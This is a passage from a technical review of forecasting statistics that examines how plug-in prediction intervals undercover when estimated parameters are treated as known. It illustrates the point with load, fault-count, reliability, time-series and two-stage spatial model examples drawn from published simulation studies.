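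r = (sum of future X)² / (h × sum of past X²)

If production keeps growing at the same steady rate, r reduces to h/n. With 20 past changes and a 10-year horizon, r is 0.5 and plug-in coverage is 89%. If a subsidy doubled the growth rate of log production, the numerator would quadruple, r would rise to 2 and coverage would fall to 74%. Plug-in coverage is therefore lowest when the planned policy departs furthest from past experience, which is also when a planner has most reason to use a covariate instead of a time trend.

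Past fluctuations in production growth would make the slope easier to estimate, because they increase the sum of squares. But Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production mostly grew smoothly in their data on 51 products and technologies.

### Errors that fade or level off

The effect of parameter error doesn't always grow with the horizon. In a stationary autoregression, each value's deviation from the long-run mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation, plus noise. The online textbook chapter *Forecasting Methods* gives the forecast deviation h steps ahead as φ^h times the latest one, so the forecast approaches the mean as h grows. Once φ^h is close to zero, an error in φ has little effect on the forecast.

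When φ = 0.8 is estimated from 50 observations and the latest value is one standard deviation from a known mean, r is, to a first approximation, 0.02 one step ahead, peaks at about 0.036 four steps ahead, and is below 0.001 at 20 steps. If the forecaster also estimates the mean, the error in that estimate makes a contribution to r that levels off at about 0.18 as the horizon grows, which corresponds to 93% coverage.

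A long horizon is therefore a concern mainly when the forecast multiplies the estimated effect by a growing quantity, such as elapsed time or cumulative production. Totals are an exception, because the error in an estimated mean levels off for each period but accumulates when a forecaster adds the periods.

### Rates and counts

Many count models are multiplicative, so a covariate changes the expected count by a percentage. Suppose the company forecasts the number of faults on its network during a heatwave. Its upstream model estimates the effect of temperature on the log fault rate, and error in that estimate gives the log rate a standard error s of 0.1. The expected number of faults, μ, is then uncertain by about 10%.

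If faults follow a Poisson distribution, the noise variance equals the mean, μ. The effect uncertainty contributes about s²μ², so

r ≈ s²μ

With the same upstream estimate (s = 0.1) in each case, r is 0.1 when the company expects 10 faults, 1 when it expects 100 and 10 when it expects 1,000. Under the normal approximation, plug-in coverage is roughly 94%, 83% and 45%. At a mean of 1,000, the plug-in interval runs from about 940 to 1,060 and the proper one from about 810 to 1,230. A count with a mean of 1,000 is equivalent to the sum of 100 counts with a mean of 10, so the rule for totals gives an r 100 times as large as for one of those counts.

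Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the forecasting model includes this extra variation, treating estimated effects as known does less damage. A negative binomial distribution, for example, has variance μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more variation. With k = 50, r at a mean of 1,000 falls from 10 to about 0.5. The upper limit of r for a single count is s²k, or 0.5 here. If the extra variation is independent from week to week, a total over many weeks has a larger r and can exceed this limit.

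Uncertainty in the log rate also raises the expected count. If the plausible values of the log rate are normal around the estimate with standard error s, averaging over them multiplies the expected count by exp(s²/2), an increase of only 0.5% for s = 0.1 but 13% for s = 0.5. Because s is proportional to the covariate value, it is five times as large at five times the temperature difference.

The higher mean isn't necessarily a better point forecast. For a fixed true effect, overestimates of the log rate raise the expected count by more than equal underestimates lower it, so the plug-in mean is too high on average, by a factor of exp(s²/2) over repeated upstream studies. Averaging over β raises it further. Averaging doesn't change the median rate, and Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs, noting that parameter uncertainty makes the expected cost diverge at long horizons. With their estimates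 for solar modules, and treating the noise as independent with known variance, the plug-in expected cost falls forever. The averaged expected cost starts to rise after about 130 years, or after 20 years if the drift is estimated from only five changes, because a small probability that costs are on a rising trend eventually dominates the average.

### When more data doesn't help

The usual result that the coverage error of plug-in forecasts shrinks as 1/n can fail when the quantity to forecast grows along with the data.

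Suppose the company counts faults over n past weeks and forecasts the total for m future weeks with the same underlying rate λ. In their 2021 review, Tian and colleagues give the error variance as (m + m²/n)λ, which makes r equal to m/n. The rate cancels out. A forecast for next year based on last year has an r of 1 and coverage of about 83%, whether the network has 100 faults a year or 100,000. For plug-in coverage to approach its nominal level, m/n has to approach zero. (Averaging over the rate is easy in this case, because with a standard prior the full predictive distribution is a negative binomial and needs no simulation.)

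In *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020), the past and future events come from the same set of units. A manufacturer has n units in service, observes which fail before some date, and forecasts how many of the survivors will fail in the next period. Given the data, that number is binomial, with an unknown failure probability p for each survivor. The manufacturer estimates p from the failures so far.

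As the number of units n grows, the error in p̂ shrinks as 1/√n, but p̂ is multiplied by more survivors, so the error in the expected number of failures grows as √n. Binomial noise also grows as √n, so the ratio of the two approaches a constant. Tian and colleagues prove that plug-in coverage therefore converges to the wrong value. They call the limiting variance ratio v₁, which plays the role of r in the earlier coverage formula. As v₁ increases, the coverage of a one-sided limit falls towards 50%, whatever level the manufacturer intended.

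The proof requires the observation and forecast periods to stay fixed while n grows. It also requires an estimator whose errors are normally distributed in large samples, and a failure probability that is strictly between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the parameters. A manufacturer can reduce v₁ by observing the units for longer before making the forecast, but not by adding units. The theorem is compatible with McLatchie and colleagues' proof that plug-in and full forecasts converge, because the forecast quantity here keeps growing with n.

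Tian and colleagues also prove that three bootstrap methods have correct coverage in the limit. Two of them average the binomial distribution over simulated values of p, much as Monte Carlo propagation does. *Direct* uses estimates from re-simulated data as they are, while *GPQ* transforms them first. *GPQ* had better coverage in simulations with very few failures. The table gives 95% lower and upper limits for three real data sets, and each pair forms a 90% interval.

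| Units | Failures so far | Plug-in | Direct | GPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units of a product, next 12 months | 80 in 48 months | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 | 20 to 47 |
| 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes, next 7 years | 8 in 3 years | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 | 23 to 1,890 |
| 1,703 aircraft bearing cages, next 300 hours of service | 6 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 20 |

For the 10,000 units, the proper interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the plug-in one, which implies an r of about 1 despite 80 observed failures. For the tubes, the plug-in interval looks precise because 20,000 tubes produce little relative binomial noise, but the failure probability is estimated from only eight cracks. Tian and colleagues consider the huge upper limits useful only as a warning. All these intervals also assume that the form of the lifetime distribution is known, which is a large assumption with eight early cracks.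 *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) repeats the warning about plug-in intervals and adds a fourth method.

### Runs of yes-or-no outcomes

The probability of k failures in a row is the average of (1 − θ)^k over the plausible success rates θ. A plug-in forecast raises one minus the estimated rate to the power k, which is always too low for k of 2 or more. For two failures, the gap is exactly the posterior variance of θ. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* gives an example with five observations, two of them successes, in which the gap is wider for four failures in a row. The plug-in probability is then 11.6% and the averaged one is 18.6%. The expected log-score loss from using the plug-in forecast is about 0.0026 for a run of two and 0.021 for a run of four.

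Forecast probabilities of rare joint failures can be much less accurate. If each of four components has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If instead the components share a failure rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, each still has a 10% chance of failing, but all four fail together 6.5 times as often.

Polson and Zantedeschi's theorem is that plugging in is worse under every strictly proper scoring rule, provided that the outcomes are exchangeable (their order carries no information), the prior allows every success rate, and the plug-in forecast uses the posterior mean. They state that averaging does better whatever the true success rate is, but their argument shows only that it does better on average over the prior. With a uniform prior, one observation and a true rate of 50%, averaging does worse, with an expected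 log loss for the next two outcomes of 1.517, compared with 1.504 for the plug-in forecast. The result therefore resembles Aitchison's first theorem, which depends on the prior, and not the second, which holds for every true mean.

For a run of fixed length, the plug-in and averaged forecasts converge as data accumulate. Polson and Zantedeschi argue that they diverge once the run length reaches about √n, where n is the number of observations. But their argument relies on an upper bound on the gap that stops shrinking, and the probability of such a long run is tiny. The relative gap still persists. After 100 observations with 40 successes, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.59% under the plug-in forecast and 0.78% under the averaged one, with the same prior as in the five-observation example.

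### Misses that come together

The coverages above, like the single-day ones, are averages over repeated upstream studies. Tian and colleagues compare methods by this average because it is a fixed property of each method, but the coverage a company gets depends on its own estimate.

Suppose the company issues 30-day forecasts for 20 similar districts, using the same β̂ in each, and the noise is independent between districts. On average, 2.4 of the 20 plug-in intervals miss the actual load. But the expected number is 1 if β̂ is exact and 6.7 if β̂ is two standard errors too low, and in the second case nearly all the misses are loads above the interval. Districts that could normally lend each other reserve capacity would then run short at the same time.

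Full predictive intervals are wider but have the same centres, so when β̂ is two standard errors too low, an average of 3.5 of the 20 still miss, again nearly all on the high side. Combining the districts as if their errors were independent would also make the national interval too narrow, even if every district's interval is correct. The simulation has to use each draw of β for all the districts, just as it does for all the days.

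Counting misses above and below the interval separately can reveal a displaced forecast before the overall miss rate does. For single days at 8 degrees above the reference, an estimate two standard errors too low raises the overall miss rate only from 5% to 5.9%. But 4.6% of loads fall above the interval and 1.3% below it, compared with 2.5% on each side for a correctly centred forecast.

Re-centring the forecast requires new information about the effect, which the company can get from its own outcomes. If the reference load is known and the noise is independent, the average forecast error over 51 days at 8 degrees estimates the displacement with a standard error of 28 MW, the same precision as the upstream study. Combining the two sources would halve the variance of the estimated effect.

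## Simulations with time-series models

The exact results so far come from simple models. Many forecasters use time-series models whose forecasts depend nonlinearly on their parameters, so researchers test plug-in intervals for these models by simulation. They choose a model and its true parameter values, generate thousands of artificial series, fit the model to each one, and count how often the intervals contain the next values. If the fitted model has the right form and noise distribution, and the process never changes, any shortfall in coverage must come from estimation error.

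This design can't show how large the error is in real use, because the researcher chooses the series length, the noise and the parameter values. These studies also estimate the effects and the noise from the same series, which many two-stage forecasts don't do, so it helps to separate the loss due to estimating the effects from the loss due to estimating other parameters.

### Load forecasts with a temperature effect

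*More accurate prediction intervals for exponential smoothing with covariates* (Göb, Lurz and Pievatolo, 2014) comes closest to the load example. Exponential smoothing keeps running estimates of a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern. After every observation, it corrects each estimate by a fixed share of the latest forecast error, called its smoothing constant. The version with covariates adds an estimated effect times the covariate's value. In two simulations, one based on electricity load and one on sales, plug-in intervals were too narrow, while intervals that allowed for estimation error had close to nominal coverage.

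*Confidence and Prediction under Covariates and Prior Information* (Lurz, 2015) gives detailed results for a load simulation of this kind. Lurz started from two nine-week series of daily electricity use in Italy, with regional temperature as the covariate. Lurz fitted a model to the first eight weeks of each series, treated it as the truth, and generated 5,000 artificial series from it per setting. Each re-fit used 56 days of data to estimate five parameters: the temperature effect, three smoothing constants and the rate at which the trend fades. Lurz then checked nominal 95% intervals against the simulated load one to seven days later, treating future temperatures as known.

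The correction works by linearisation. First, Lurz writes every past and future load as a function of the parameters and the daily errors. This function is nonlinear, so the second step replaces it with its tangent at the estimated values. The result is a linear regression with autocorrelated errors, in which the slopes of the loads with respect to the parameters take the place of covariates. Ordinary regression theory then gives an interval for the load k days ahead,

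ŷ_k ± t × σ̂ × √u_k, where u_k = w_k + m_k′(M′M)⁻¹m_k

Here t is a quantile of the t distribution with 51 degrees of freedom, and w_k is the variance of the noise that accumulates over the k days, in units of σ². M holds the slopes for the past days and m_k holds those for the forecast day, both adjusted for the autocorrelation. For a forecast one day ahead, w_k is 1 and u_k is 1 + r.

The table shows coverage for one-day-ahead forecasts. The middle column uses the plug-in formula with a noise estimate adjusted for the number of fitted parameters. Laplace errors have heavier tails than normal ones.

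| Series and error distribution | Plug-in | Plug-in, better noise estimate | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, normal | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Second series, normal | 90.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| First series, Laplace | 91.4% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Second series, Laplace | 89.7% | 90.1% | 92.0% |

With normal errors, the better noise estimate adds about half a point. The last step adds 1.7 points in the first series and 2.3 in the second. By a rough calculation, 0.6 or 0.7 of a point of that comes from using a t quantile instead of a normal one. The rest, about 1 point in the first series and 1.6 in the second, comes from allowing for uncertainty about the five parameters. A regression with five coefficients and 56 observations has an average r of 5/56, or 0.09, and the coverage formula predicts a loss of 1 point at that value. So the first series behaves much like an ordinary regression.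 The second loses more, and linearising doesn't recover all of the loss.

Only part of this loss comes from the temperature effect, which is one of five parameters. Lurz considers the covariate the most likely reason for the poor plug-in coverage, because Kim and colleagues found good coverage in a 2011 study of tourist arrivals that used no covariates. This may be right, but Lurz did not test it directly by running a simulation without temperature.

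The comparison is harder to interpret at longer horizons because the plug-in interval, as Lurz defines it, uses the one-day error variance at every horizon and so also leaves out the noise that accumulates in between. In the first series with normal errors, its coverage is 84.4% six days ahead but 93.2% seven days ahead, probably because Lurz used different true parameters for each horizon. The smoothing constant for the level is 0.55 in the six-day simulation and 0.001 in the seven-day one, where almost no noise accumulates.

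The linearised intervals do include that noise, and the best version covers 90.1% and 95.2% of outcomes in the same two cases. But seven days ahead in the second series, it covers only 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for the plug-in interval. A linear approximation to a nonlinear model can evidently leave much of the error uncorrected.

### Short and long series

Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, varied the length of the series. ARIMA models forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. The one they simulated is equivalent to additive Holt–Winters smoothing, a common form of exponential smoothing with a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and it has no covariates. They compared plug-in intervals with a linear approximation similar to Lurz's and with a simulation method. (They also tried a textbook rule of thumb, which did about as well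 as the plug-in method on quarterly data and much worse on monthly data.)

The simulation method is a form of Monte Carlo propagation. It repeatedly draws a noise variance and a set of smoothing constants from their approximate posterior distribution, sets any negative constants to zero, and simulates a future path from the resulting values. It holds the estimated starting level, trend and seasonal pattern fixed, so it leaves out the error in those estimates.

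The table gives average coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100 is ideal. Each value pools 90%, 95% and 99% intervals and all horizons up to two years.

| Length of series | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 quarters | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| 36 quarters | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| 72 quarters | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| 36 months | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| 72 months | 90 | 93 | 95 |

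With 16 quarters of data, the plug-in intervals contain roughly 64% of outcomes. This is close to the 67% that the coverage formula gives for a 95% interval when r is 3, so the undercoverage is severe. Simulation improves coverage over plugging in by 21 percentage points at 16 quarters, 8 at 36 and 3 at 72. Each row is based on only 120 simulated series, so the last difference may be partly due to chance.

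The advantage depends on more than the number of observations. With 36 observations, it is 8 points for quarterly data but 20 for monthly data, where the model has twelve seasonal terms instead of four and only three years of data to estimate them from.

Intervals can also be very uneven when the average is near 100. For monthly data 24 months ahead, the simulation method averages 95, but 44% of its intervals are so wide that they contain every simulated outcome, so others must miss many. Even among plug-in intervals, 22% contain every outcome at this horizon. This could not happen in the linear model with known noise, where the plug-in interval is always narrower than the proper one. In exponential smoothing, overestimating the smoothing constant means overestimating how fast noise accumulates, which can make a plug-in interval much too wide.

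Other methods have also done well in simulations. Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business forecasting with exponential smoothing*, got the most reliable intervals for simpler smoothing models from a parametric bootstrap, which re-estimates the model on artificial series generated from the fitted one. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* instead reduces the estimation error itself by pulling the smoothing constants towards smaller values, which improved both point forecasts and intervals. It also finds that both are affected by the estimated starting values, which Snyder and colleagues' simulation method holds fixed.

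### Comparing measured coverage with the formula

In *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, Helske and Nyblom (2015) generated 50,000 series of 30 observations from each of several autoregressions and computed nominal 90% intervals. In first-order models, which use only the latest value and an intercept, plug-in intervals covered the next observation less than 88% of the time for every coefficient tested. For comparison, regression theory gives 87.7% coverage for two coefficients, 30 observations and an estimated noise variance.

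For forecasts one step ahead, the remedy is the ordinary regression interval with a t quantile, the same formula that Siegert and colleagues apply to weather forecasts. The formula isn't strictly valid here because the covariates are past values of the outcome, but its coverage was still very nearly 90%, and 89.4% when the coefficient was 0.9. No such formula exists for longer horizons, so Helske and Nyblom draw coefficients and noise variances from the posterior and average the resulting forecast probabilities.

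They also simulated from models fitted to 40 years of economic growth in the United Kingdom and Spain, with coefficients of 0.35 and 0.65. The table compares these results with those in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models* (Cooley and Parke, 1987), which forecasts the result of a policy change. Its model is a first-order autoregression with a true coefficient of 0.9, estimated from 100 observations. The policy adds exactly 1 to the constant in every future period, so its immediate effect is known. The true long-run effect is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but the forecast of it depends heavily on the estimated coefficient. An estimate of 0.86 would give a long-run effect of about 7.

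| Forecast | Nominal | r | Formula coverage | Plug-in coverage | Coverage with parameters drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK growth, 1 year ahead | 90% | 0.05 | 89.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| UK growth, 10 years | 90% | 0.05 | 89.1% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Spanish growth, 1 year | 90% | 0.05 | 89.1% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Spanish growth, 10 years | 90% | 0.12 | 88.0% | 85.0% | 89.2% |
| Policy change, 5 steps | 80% | 0.10 | 78% | 74% | 77% |
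| Policy change, 10 steps | 80% | 0.39 | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| Policy change, 20 steps | 80% | 1.37 | 60% | 54% | 75% |

For the growth models, r comes from the sample size and the coefficient. For the policy forecasts, it comes from the standard deviations that Cooley and Parke report with and without parameter uncertainty. The formula underestimates the shortfall in every row.

For forecasts one year ahead, the estimated noise accounts for nearly all of the difference. Including it lowers the formula's prediction for both countries to 88.3%, almost exactly what Helske and Nyblom measured.

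The larger differences at long horizons have another cause. In an autoregression, the coefficient determines both where the forecast is centred and how much noise accumulates, but r reflects only errors in the centre. Estimates of the coefficient also tend to be too low. Cooley and Parke measured an average error of −0.038 with 100 observations, which is two thirds of the standard error. At 20 steps after the policy change, the plug-in forecast's standard deviation therefore averages 2.10, while the true standard deviation of the noise is 2.28. The forecast's centre averages 7.63, while the true expected value is 8.78. A calculation based on the normal distribution that includes both errors gives coverage of 55%, compared with a measured 54%.

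Most of the misses are above the interval. A nominal 80% interval should leave 10% of outcomes above its upper limit, but at 20 steps 35% of outcomes exceed the plug-in limit. Drawing the coefficients as well as the noise reduces this to 19%. Much of the remaining error comes from the bias, which the covariance matrix V does not measure.

Cooley and Parke also forecast the same model without a policy change, starting from a value of 5. At 20 steps, plug-in coverage was then 71%, compared with 54% for the policy forecast, although the estimates came from the same amount of data. A planned change lowered coverage in the same way in the experience-curve example. (Cooley and Parke averaged over only 200 simulated samples, so differences of a point or two between their figures aren't reliable.)

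These results make it hard to name a series length at which the correction stops mattering. Helske and Nyblom report that with 100 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, plug-in coverage ten steps ahead is roughly nominal. The formula gives a similar result, with an r of 0.03 and coverage of 89.5%. Cooley and Parke also had 100 observations, but their coefficient was 0.9. Helske and Nyblom give no general rule because the answer depends on the length of the series, the horizon, the order of the model and its coefficients. They suggest propagating parameter uncertainty by default, since it is quick for these models and rarely did worse than the plug-in method.

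The forecaster still has to choose a prior, and priors with similar average coverage can give different intervals for a particular series. For Spanish growth ten years ahead, two standard priors have simulated coverage of 89.2% and 89.5%, but their upper limits for the real series are 8.0% and 9.8%. Helske and Nyblom trace the difference to an unusual first observation and prefer the prior with the lower limit in this case.

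### Estimating coefficients or choosing the model

In all the simulations above, the forecaster knows which model generated the data. The experiment on freerangestats.info relaxes this assumption in one of two parallel runs. It generated 10,000 series of 100 values from an ARIMA model with one autoregressive term, one moving-average term (a coefficient on the previous error) and one round of differencing (modelling the changes instead of the levels). Each fit used the first 90 values, and the experiment tested whether plug-in intervals contained the last ten.

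In one run, the software was given the number of terms and estimated only the coefficients and the noise. Coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. This fits the theory, since two coefficients and about 90 observations give an average r of 0.02 one step ahead. In the other run, the software also selected the number of terms and the amount of differencing from the data. Coverage was clearly lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. The author suspects that wrong choices about differencing cause most of this shortfall, because they change the forecast trend.

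At this sample size, choosing the model's form caused a larger shortfall than estimating its coefficients, which supports Chatfield's ranking of the two. The experiment probably understates the difference, because the software was choosing within the family of models that had generated the data. For a two-stage forecaster, V describes the error in β̂ given the upstream team's chosen model, so propagating V would correct only the smaller shortfall.

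Neither run allowed the process itself to change. Helske and Nyblom's real growth forecasts, made with data up to 2001, covered a period that included the financial crisis. Growth in 2009 fell below the 90% interval in both countries, whether or not the interval accounted for parameter uncertainty.

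## Simulations where the second model is re-fitted

Plugging in the first model's output often works much better when that output is a covariate in a second model fitted to its own outcome data, as in the pollution and mortality example.

Suppose the electricity company regresses past daily loads on the temperatures that a weather service forecast for those days. The true temperatures scatter around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. At 50 MW per degree, this adds 150 MW of noise to the outcome noise of 200 MW, and the regression estimates the total noise, √(200² + 150²) = 250 MW. Its 95% intervals then cover about 95% of loads, even though the company does not know how accurate the weather forecasts were. Intervals based on the outcome noise of 200 MW alone would cover only 88%.

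### How the noise term absorbs upstream error

Larin and Kowal analyse this effect in the simple model described earlier, where an outcome y depends on an unknown exposure ζ with coefficient θ. If ζ̂ is the upstream model's posterior mean for the exposure, then

y = β₀ + θζ̂ + θ(ζ − ζ̂) + ε

If the upstream model is correct, its error, ζ − ζ̂, is unrelated to ζ̂. The regression therefore can't separate θ(ζ − ζ̂) from the noise ε, and its noise estimate includes both.

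In their main simulation, true exposures and measurement errors both have variance 1, θ is 4 and the noise variance is 2. Each exposure has a remaining variance of 0.5 after the upstream model is fitted, so the plug-in regression estimates a noise variance of 2 + 16 × 0.5 = 10. This overestimates the outcome noise but is the correct variance for a forecast based on ζ̂. A forecaster who used the true noise variance of 2 with ζ̂ would have an r of 4 and coverage of 62%.

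Fitting the regression to one set of upstream draws at a time shrinks the coefficient, here from 4 to 2. The flatter line leaves more scatter around it, so the estimated noise variance rises to 14.

Larin and Kowal also ran the simulation with other coefficients. The table compares the formulas with the simulation results. Each measured value is the distance between a method's posterior distribution for the noise variance and the posterior from an exact joint analysis. This distance is roughly the gap between the centres of the two distributions.

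| True θ | Excess noise variance, plug-in (formula) | Plug-in (measured) | Excess, feeding in draws (formula) | Feeding in draws (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.6 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 112.5 | 111 | 169 | 167 |

The simulations used 100 data sets of 200 observations each, with 500 upstream draws for the methods and 1,000 new outcomes per data set for testing 95% prediction intervals. When upstream errors were independent between cases, all the methods in the forecast comparison had adequate coverage, but feeding in draws made the intervals too wide. The formulas give these intervals a half-width of about 7.8, compared with 6.2 for the plug-in intervals, and coverage of nearly 98%.

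The halved coefficient matters more when the model is used to predict a policy's effect. If a clean-air rule lowered every true exposure by 2, the average outcome would fall by 8. A model fitted to draws would predict a fall of 4, while the plug-in regression would predict a fall of about 8.

### Where absorption fails

In a second setting, Larin and Kowal gave both the exposures and the measurement errors a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of cases. The intervals from many of the methods then covered too few outcomes. Only feeding in draws and their own joint method, described below, gave coverage close to 95%.

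The reason is that 30% of the upstream error variance is common to all the cases in a data set. A common error moves every outcome by the same amount, so it ends up in the regression's intercept. The noise term absorbs only the other 70%, which makes the estimated noise variance 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.6. When new cases have a different common error, the forecast leaves it out and still includes the old one through the intercept. Each of these errors adds 2.4 to the variance of the forecast error, for a total of 12.4. A nominal 95% interval based on the estimated variance of 7.6 would cover about 87.5% of outcomes.

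Feeding in draws does well in this setting partly by luck. It still halves the coefficient, but it also overestimates the noise, which happens to offset most of the missing common error. A rough calculation gives coverage of 93%.

An error shared by all the temperature forecasts is harmless if it stays the same. If the weather service always forecasts one degree too high, the regression's intercept corrects for it. But if the service fixes the fault without telling the company, every load forecast will be 50 MW too low until someone re-fits the regression, and these errors add up in monthly totals.

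Absorption also fails when the upstream model is less accurate for the forecast cases than for the fitting cases, because the noise term reflects the average accuracy in the fitting data. In the simulation with independent errors, the exposure of a new county with no pollution measurement has a variance of 1 instead of 0.5. Its outcome has a forecast variance of 18 instead of 10, so the plug-in interval has only 86% coverage. For a county whose exposure has a variance of 0.1, coverage is above 99%. Average coverage can be close to the nominal level even when intervals are too narrow for the first kind of county and too wide for the second.

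This is a realistic worry for pollution. Larin and Kowal's real-data analysis uses an upstream model whose estimates are higher and more uncertain in the south-central United States than elsewhere. A regression fitted to the whole country would probably understate the uncertainty there. Their simulations don't test this because they draw the new cases from the same distribution as the old ones.

A forecaster who has the upstream variance for each case can correct the forecast variance. In the example, the forecaster subtracts the average absorbed error, 16 × 0.5, from the estimated noise variance of 10, then adds 16 times the upstream variance of the case being forecast. Omitting the subtraction counts the upstream error twice, which is easy to do by fitting the regression to ζ̂ and then simulating forecasts from draws of the exposure. For a case with average upstream variance, the forecast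 variance would then be 18 instead of 10, and the intervals would be about a third too wide.

### Uncertainty about the second model's coefficients

A separate line of work tests whether two-stage methods give the right uncertainty about the second model's parameters. In *Validating Uncertainty Propagation Approaches for Two-Stage Bayesian Spatial Models Using Simulation-Based Calibration*, Villejo, Martino and colleagues (2025) find that plugging in understates this uncertainty and that feeding in draws, which they call resampling, represents it correctly. This seems to contradict Larin and Kowal's conclusion.

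In simulation-based calibration, researchers draw parameter values from the prior, simulate both data sets from them, and apply the method under test. They then record where the true value ranks among draws from the resulting posterior. If the method is correct, every rank occurs about equally often over many repetitions. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value ranks near the top or bottom too often.

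In the first experiment, 80 stations measured an exposure with error, and a second model related outcomes at 80 other places to the estimated exposure, with intercept γ₀ and slope γ₁. Over 1,000 repetitions, the plug-in posteriors for both coefficients were too narrow, while the ranks from resampling were consistent with a correct method. The results were similar for counts by district. In a more nonlinear count model, resampling was still correct for the slope but slightly biased for the intercept.

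Larin and Kowal's simulation results differ from the other paper's for both methods. Plug-in intervals for the coefficient were wider than those from the exact joint analysis, and feeding in draws produced 95% intervals that never contained the true coefficient.

A simpler model that Villejo and colleagues also tested helps to explain why. In it, the exposure is a straight-line function of a known covariate w, such as elevation:

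μ = b₀ + b₁w, and y = γ₀ + γ₁μ + e

The upstream team estimates b₀ and b₁. If its estimate of b₁ is 10% too high, differences in exposure between places look 10% too large, and the second regression estimates a γ₁ that is about 9% too low as a result. The fitted outcomes don't change, so the estimated noise doesn't increase. The upstream error affects only γ₀ and γ₁, and the plug-in standard errors don't account for it.

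Resampling is right for this model because, for any draw of b₀ and b₁, the second regression can adjust γ₀ and γ₁ to fit the outcomes equally well. A joint analysis would therefore also weight all the draws about equally, apart from a small influence of the priors.

The full spatial experiment is close to this case. Its exposure also includes a random field, a smooth pattern across the map that the covariate doesn't predict. The field has a standard deviation of 0.6, while the covariate, with a standard deviation of 2 and a slope of 3, contributes a standard deviation of 6. The field also varies slowly, with a range of 4 distance units compared with 0.6 for the covariate, so neighbouring places share most of its error. The draws therefore add little independent scatter to the exposures, whereas in Larin and Kowal's main simulation independent scatter makes up half the variance of the draws.

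Villejo and colleagues also define the goal of resampling as the equally weighted average of the second model's posteriors over the upstream draws, while Larin and Kowal aim for the joint posterior, which is generally a different distribution. But this difference can't explain why resampling passed the calibration test, because the test compares a method with the true parameter values, whatever distribution the method aims for. A method that estimated a coefficient at half its true size would have failed. So the designs explain the conflict, and the finding that resampling is correct applies only where upstream errors are small or mostly shared. Villejo and colleagues expect resampling to work in more complex models too and say that only a new calibration test could confirm this, but it already fails in Larin and Kowal's simple model.

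Villejo and colleagues' application shows a mild version of the problem. It relates dengue cases in 82 Philippine provinces to relative humidity, estimated from 56 weather stations. In two versions of the model, the humidity coefficient was 2% and 7% lower with resampling than with plugging in the estimated humidity, and its standard deviation was about 10% larger. They note that two earlier studies found the same shift towards zero.

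The estimated dengue risks for each province were nevertheless very similar under all the methods, because differences in the intercept offset differences in the coefficient. This matters more to a forecaster than the coefficients do. In the straight-line model, plug-in forecasts of new outcomes are as good as if b₀ and b₁ were known, provided the forecaster keeps using the same upstream estimates. But the plug-in standard errors would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of changing the exposure or planned to use γ₁ with exposures from another source.

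### Joint fitting and cut feedback

A joint analysis lets the outcomes influence which exposures are plausible:

p(ζ | y, z) ∝ p(y | ζ) p(ζ | z)

Here z is the upstream data. The last factor is the upstream posterior, and the factor before it gives more weight to exposures that fit the outcomes. If a county's mortality is higher than expected from its predicted exposure, the joint analysis raises the estimated exposure somewhat.

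Weighting each upstream draw by how well it fits the outcomes fails as a way to run a joint analysis from a file of draws, because each draw contains an exposure for every county and hardly any draw fits every county well. In one of Larin and Kowal's simulations with 200 cases, a single draw out of 1,000 received over 40% of the weight.

Larin and Kowal instead weight each county's exposures separately, using only that county's outcome, and assemble new sets of exposures from the weighted values. This ignores correlations between counties, so a second round of weighting favours the sets whose correlations match those in the original draws. They then re-estimate the coefficients and repeat the cycle thousands of times. The method requires only the draws from the upstream team. Its results closely matched those of the exact joint analysis, whether or not errors were correlated. Omitting the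 second round of weighting made it clearly less accurate when they were.

They also applied these methods to mortality in 452 south-central counties. Plugging in and the joint method gave nearly identical estimates of the effect of fine particles on mortality, both with 95% intervals above zero. Feeding in draws gave a much wider interval that included zero. Larin and Kowal suggest that plugging in did well because the real effect is small, and the absorbed variance is proportional to θ².

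They then built partly artificial data sets with larger effects. In these, every method except the joint one, including plugging in, gave coefficient estimates that were biased towards zero and had poor coverage. But they generated the artificial outcomes from exposures that the joint method had produced, which gives that method an advantage. These exposures no longer scatter around the upstream mean as the upstream posterior implies, and the plug-in coefficient is unbiased only if they do.

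There is also evidence that joint fitting can improve forecasts. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) study forecasts that average the distributions from several models. Forecasters usually fit each model separately and then choose the weights that give the combination the best score. The paper proves that in large samples, practically all the sampling variation in the combination's expected score comes from estimating the models rather than the weights. The weights maximise the combination's score, and a function is flat at its maximum, so small errors in the weights hardly change the score. Errors in the model parameters matter more because those parameters are chosen to maximise each model's own score. Fitting everything in one step makes the combination more accurate and less variable, which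 the paper illustrates with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1988 to 2021. However, a joint fit often has too many parameters to be practical.

Joint fitting has a drawback when the second model is wrong. Suppose a mortality model leaves out income, and poorer counties have higher death rates. Joint fitting could raise the estimated pollution in poor counties to account for some of those deaths, which would distort both the pollution map and the estimated effect of pollution on mortality. The risk is greatest when there are few data for the first model. Villejo, Martino and Illian (2025), in *Linking Climate and Dengue in the Philippines*, give this risk as one reason for using two stages, since the country's network of weather stations is sparse.

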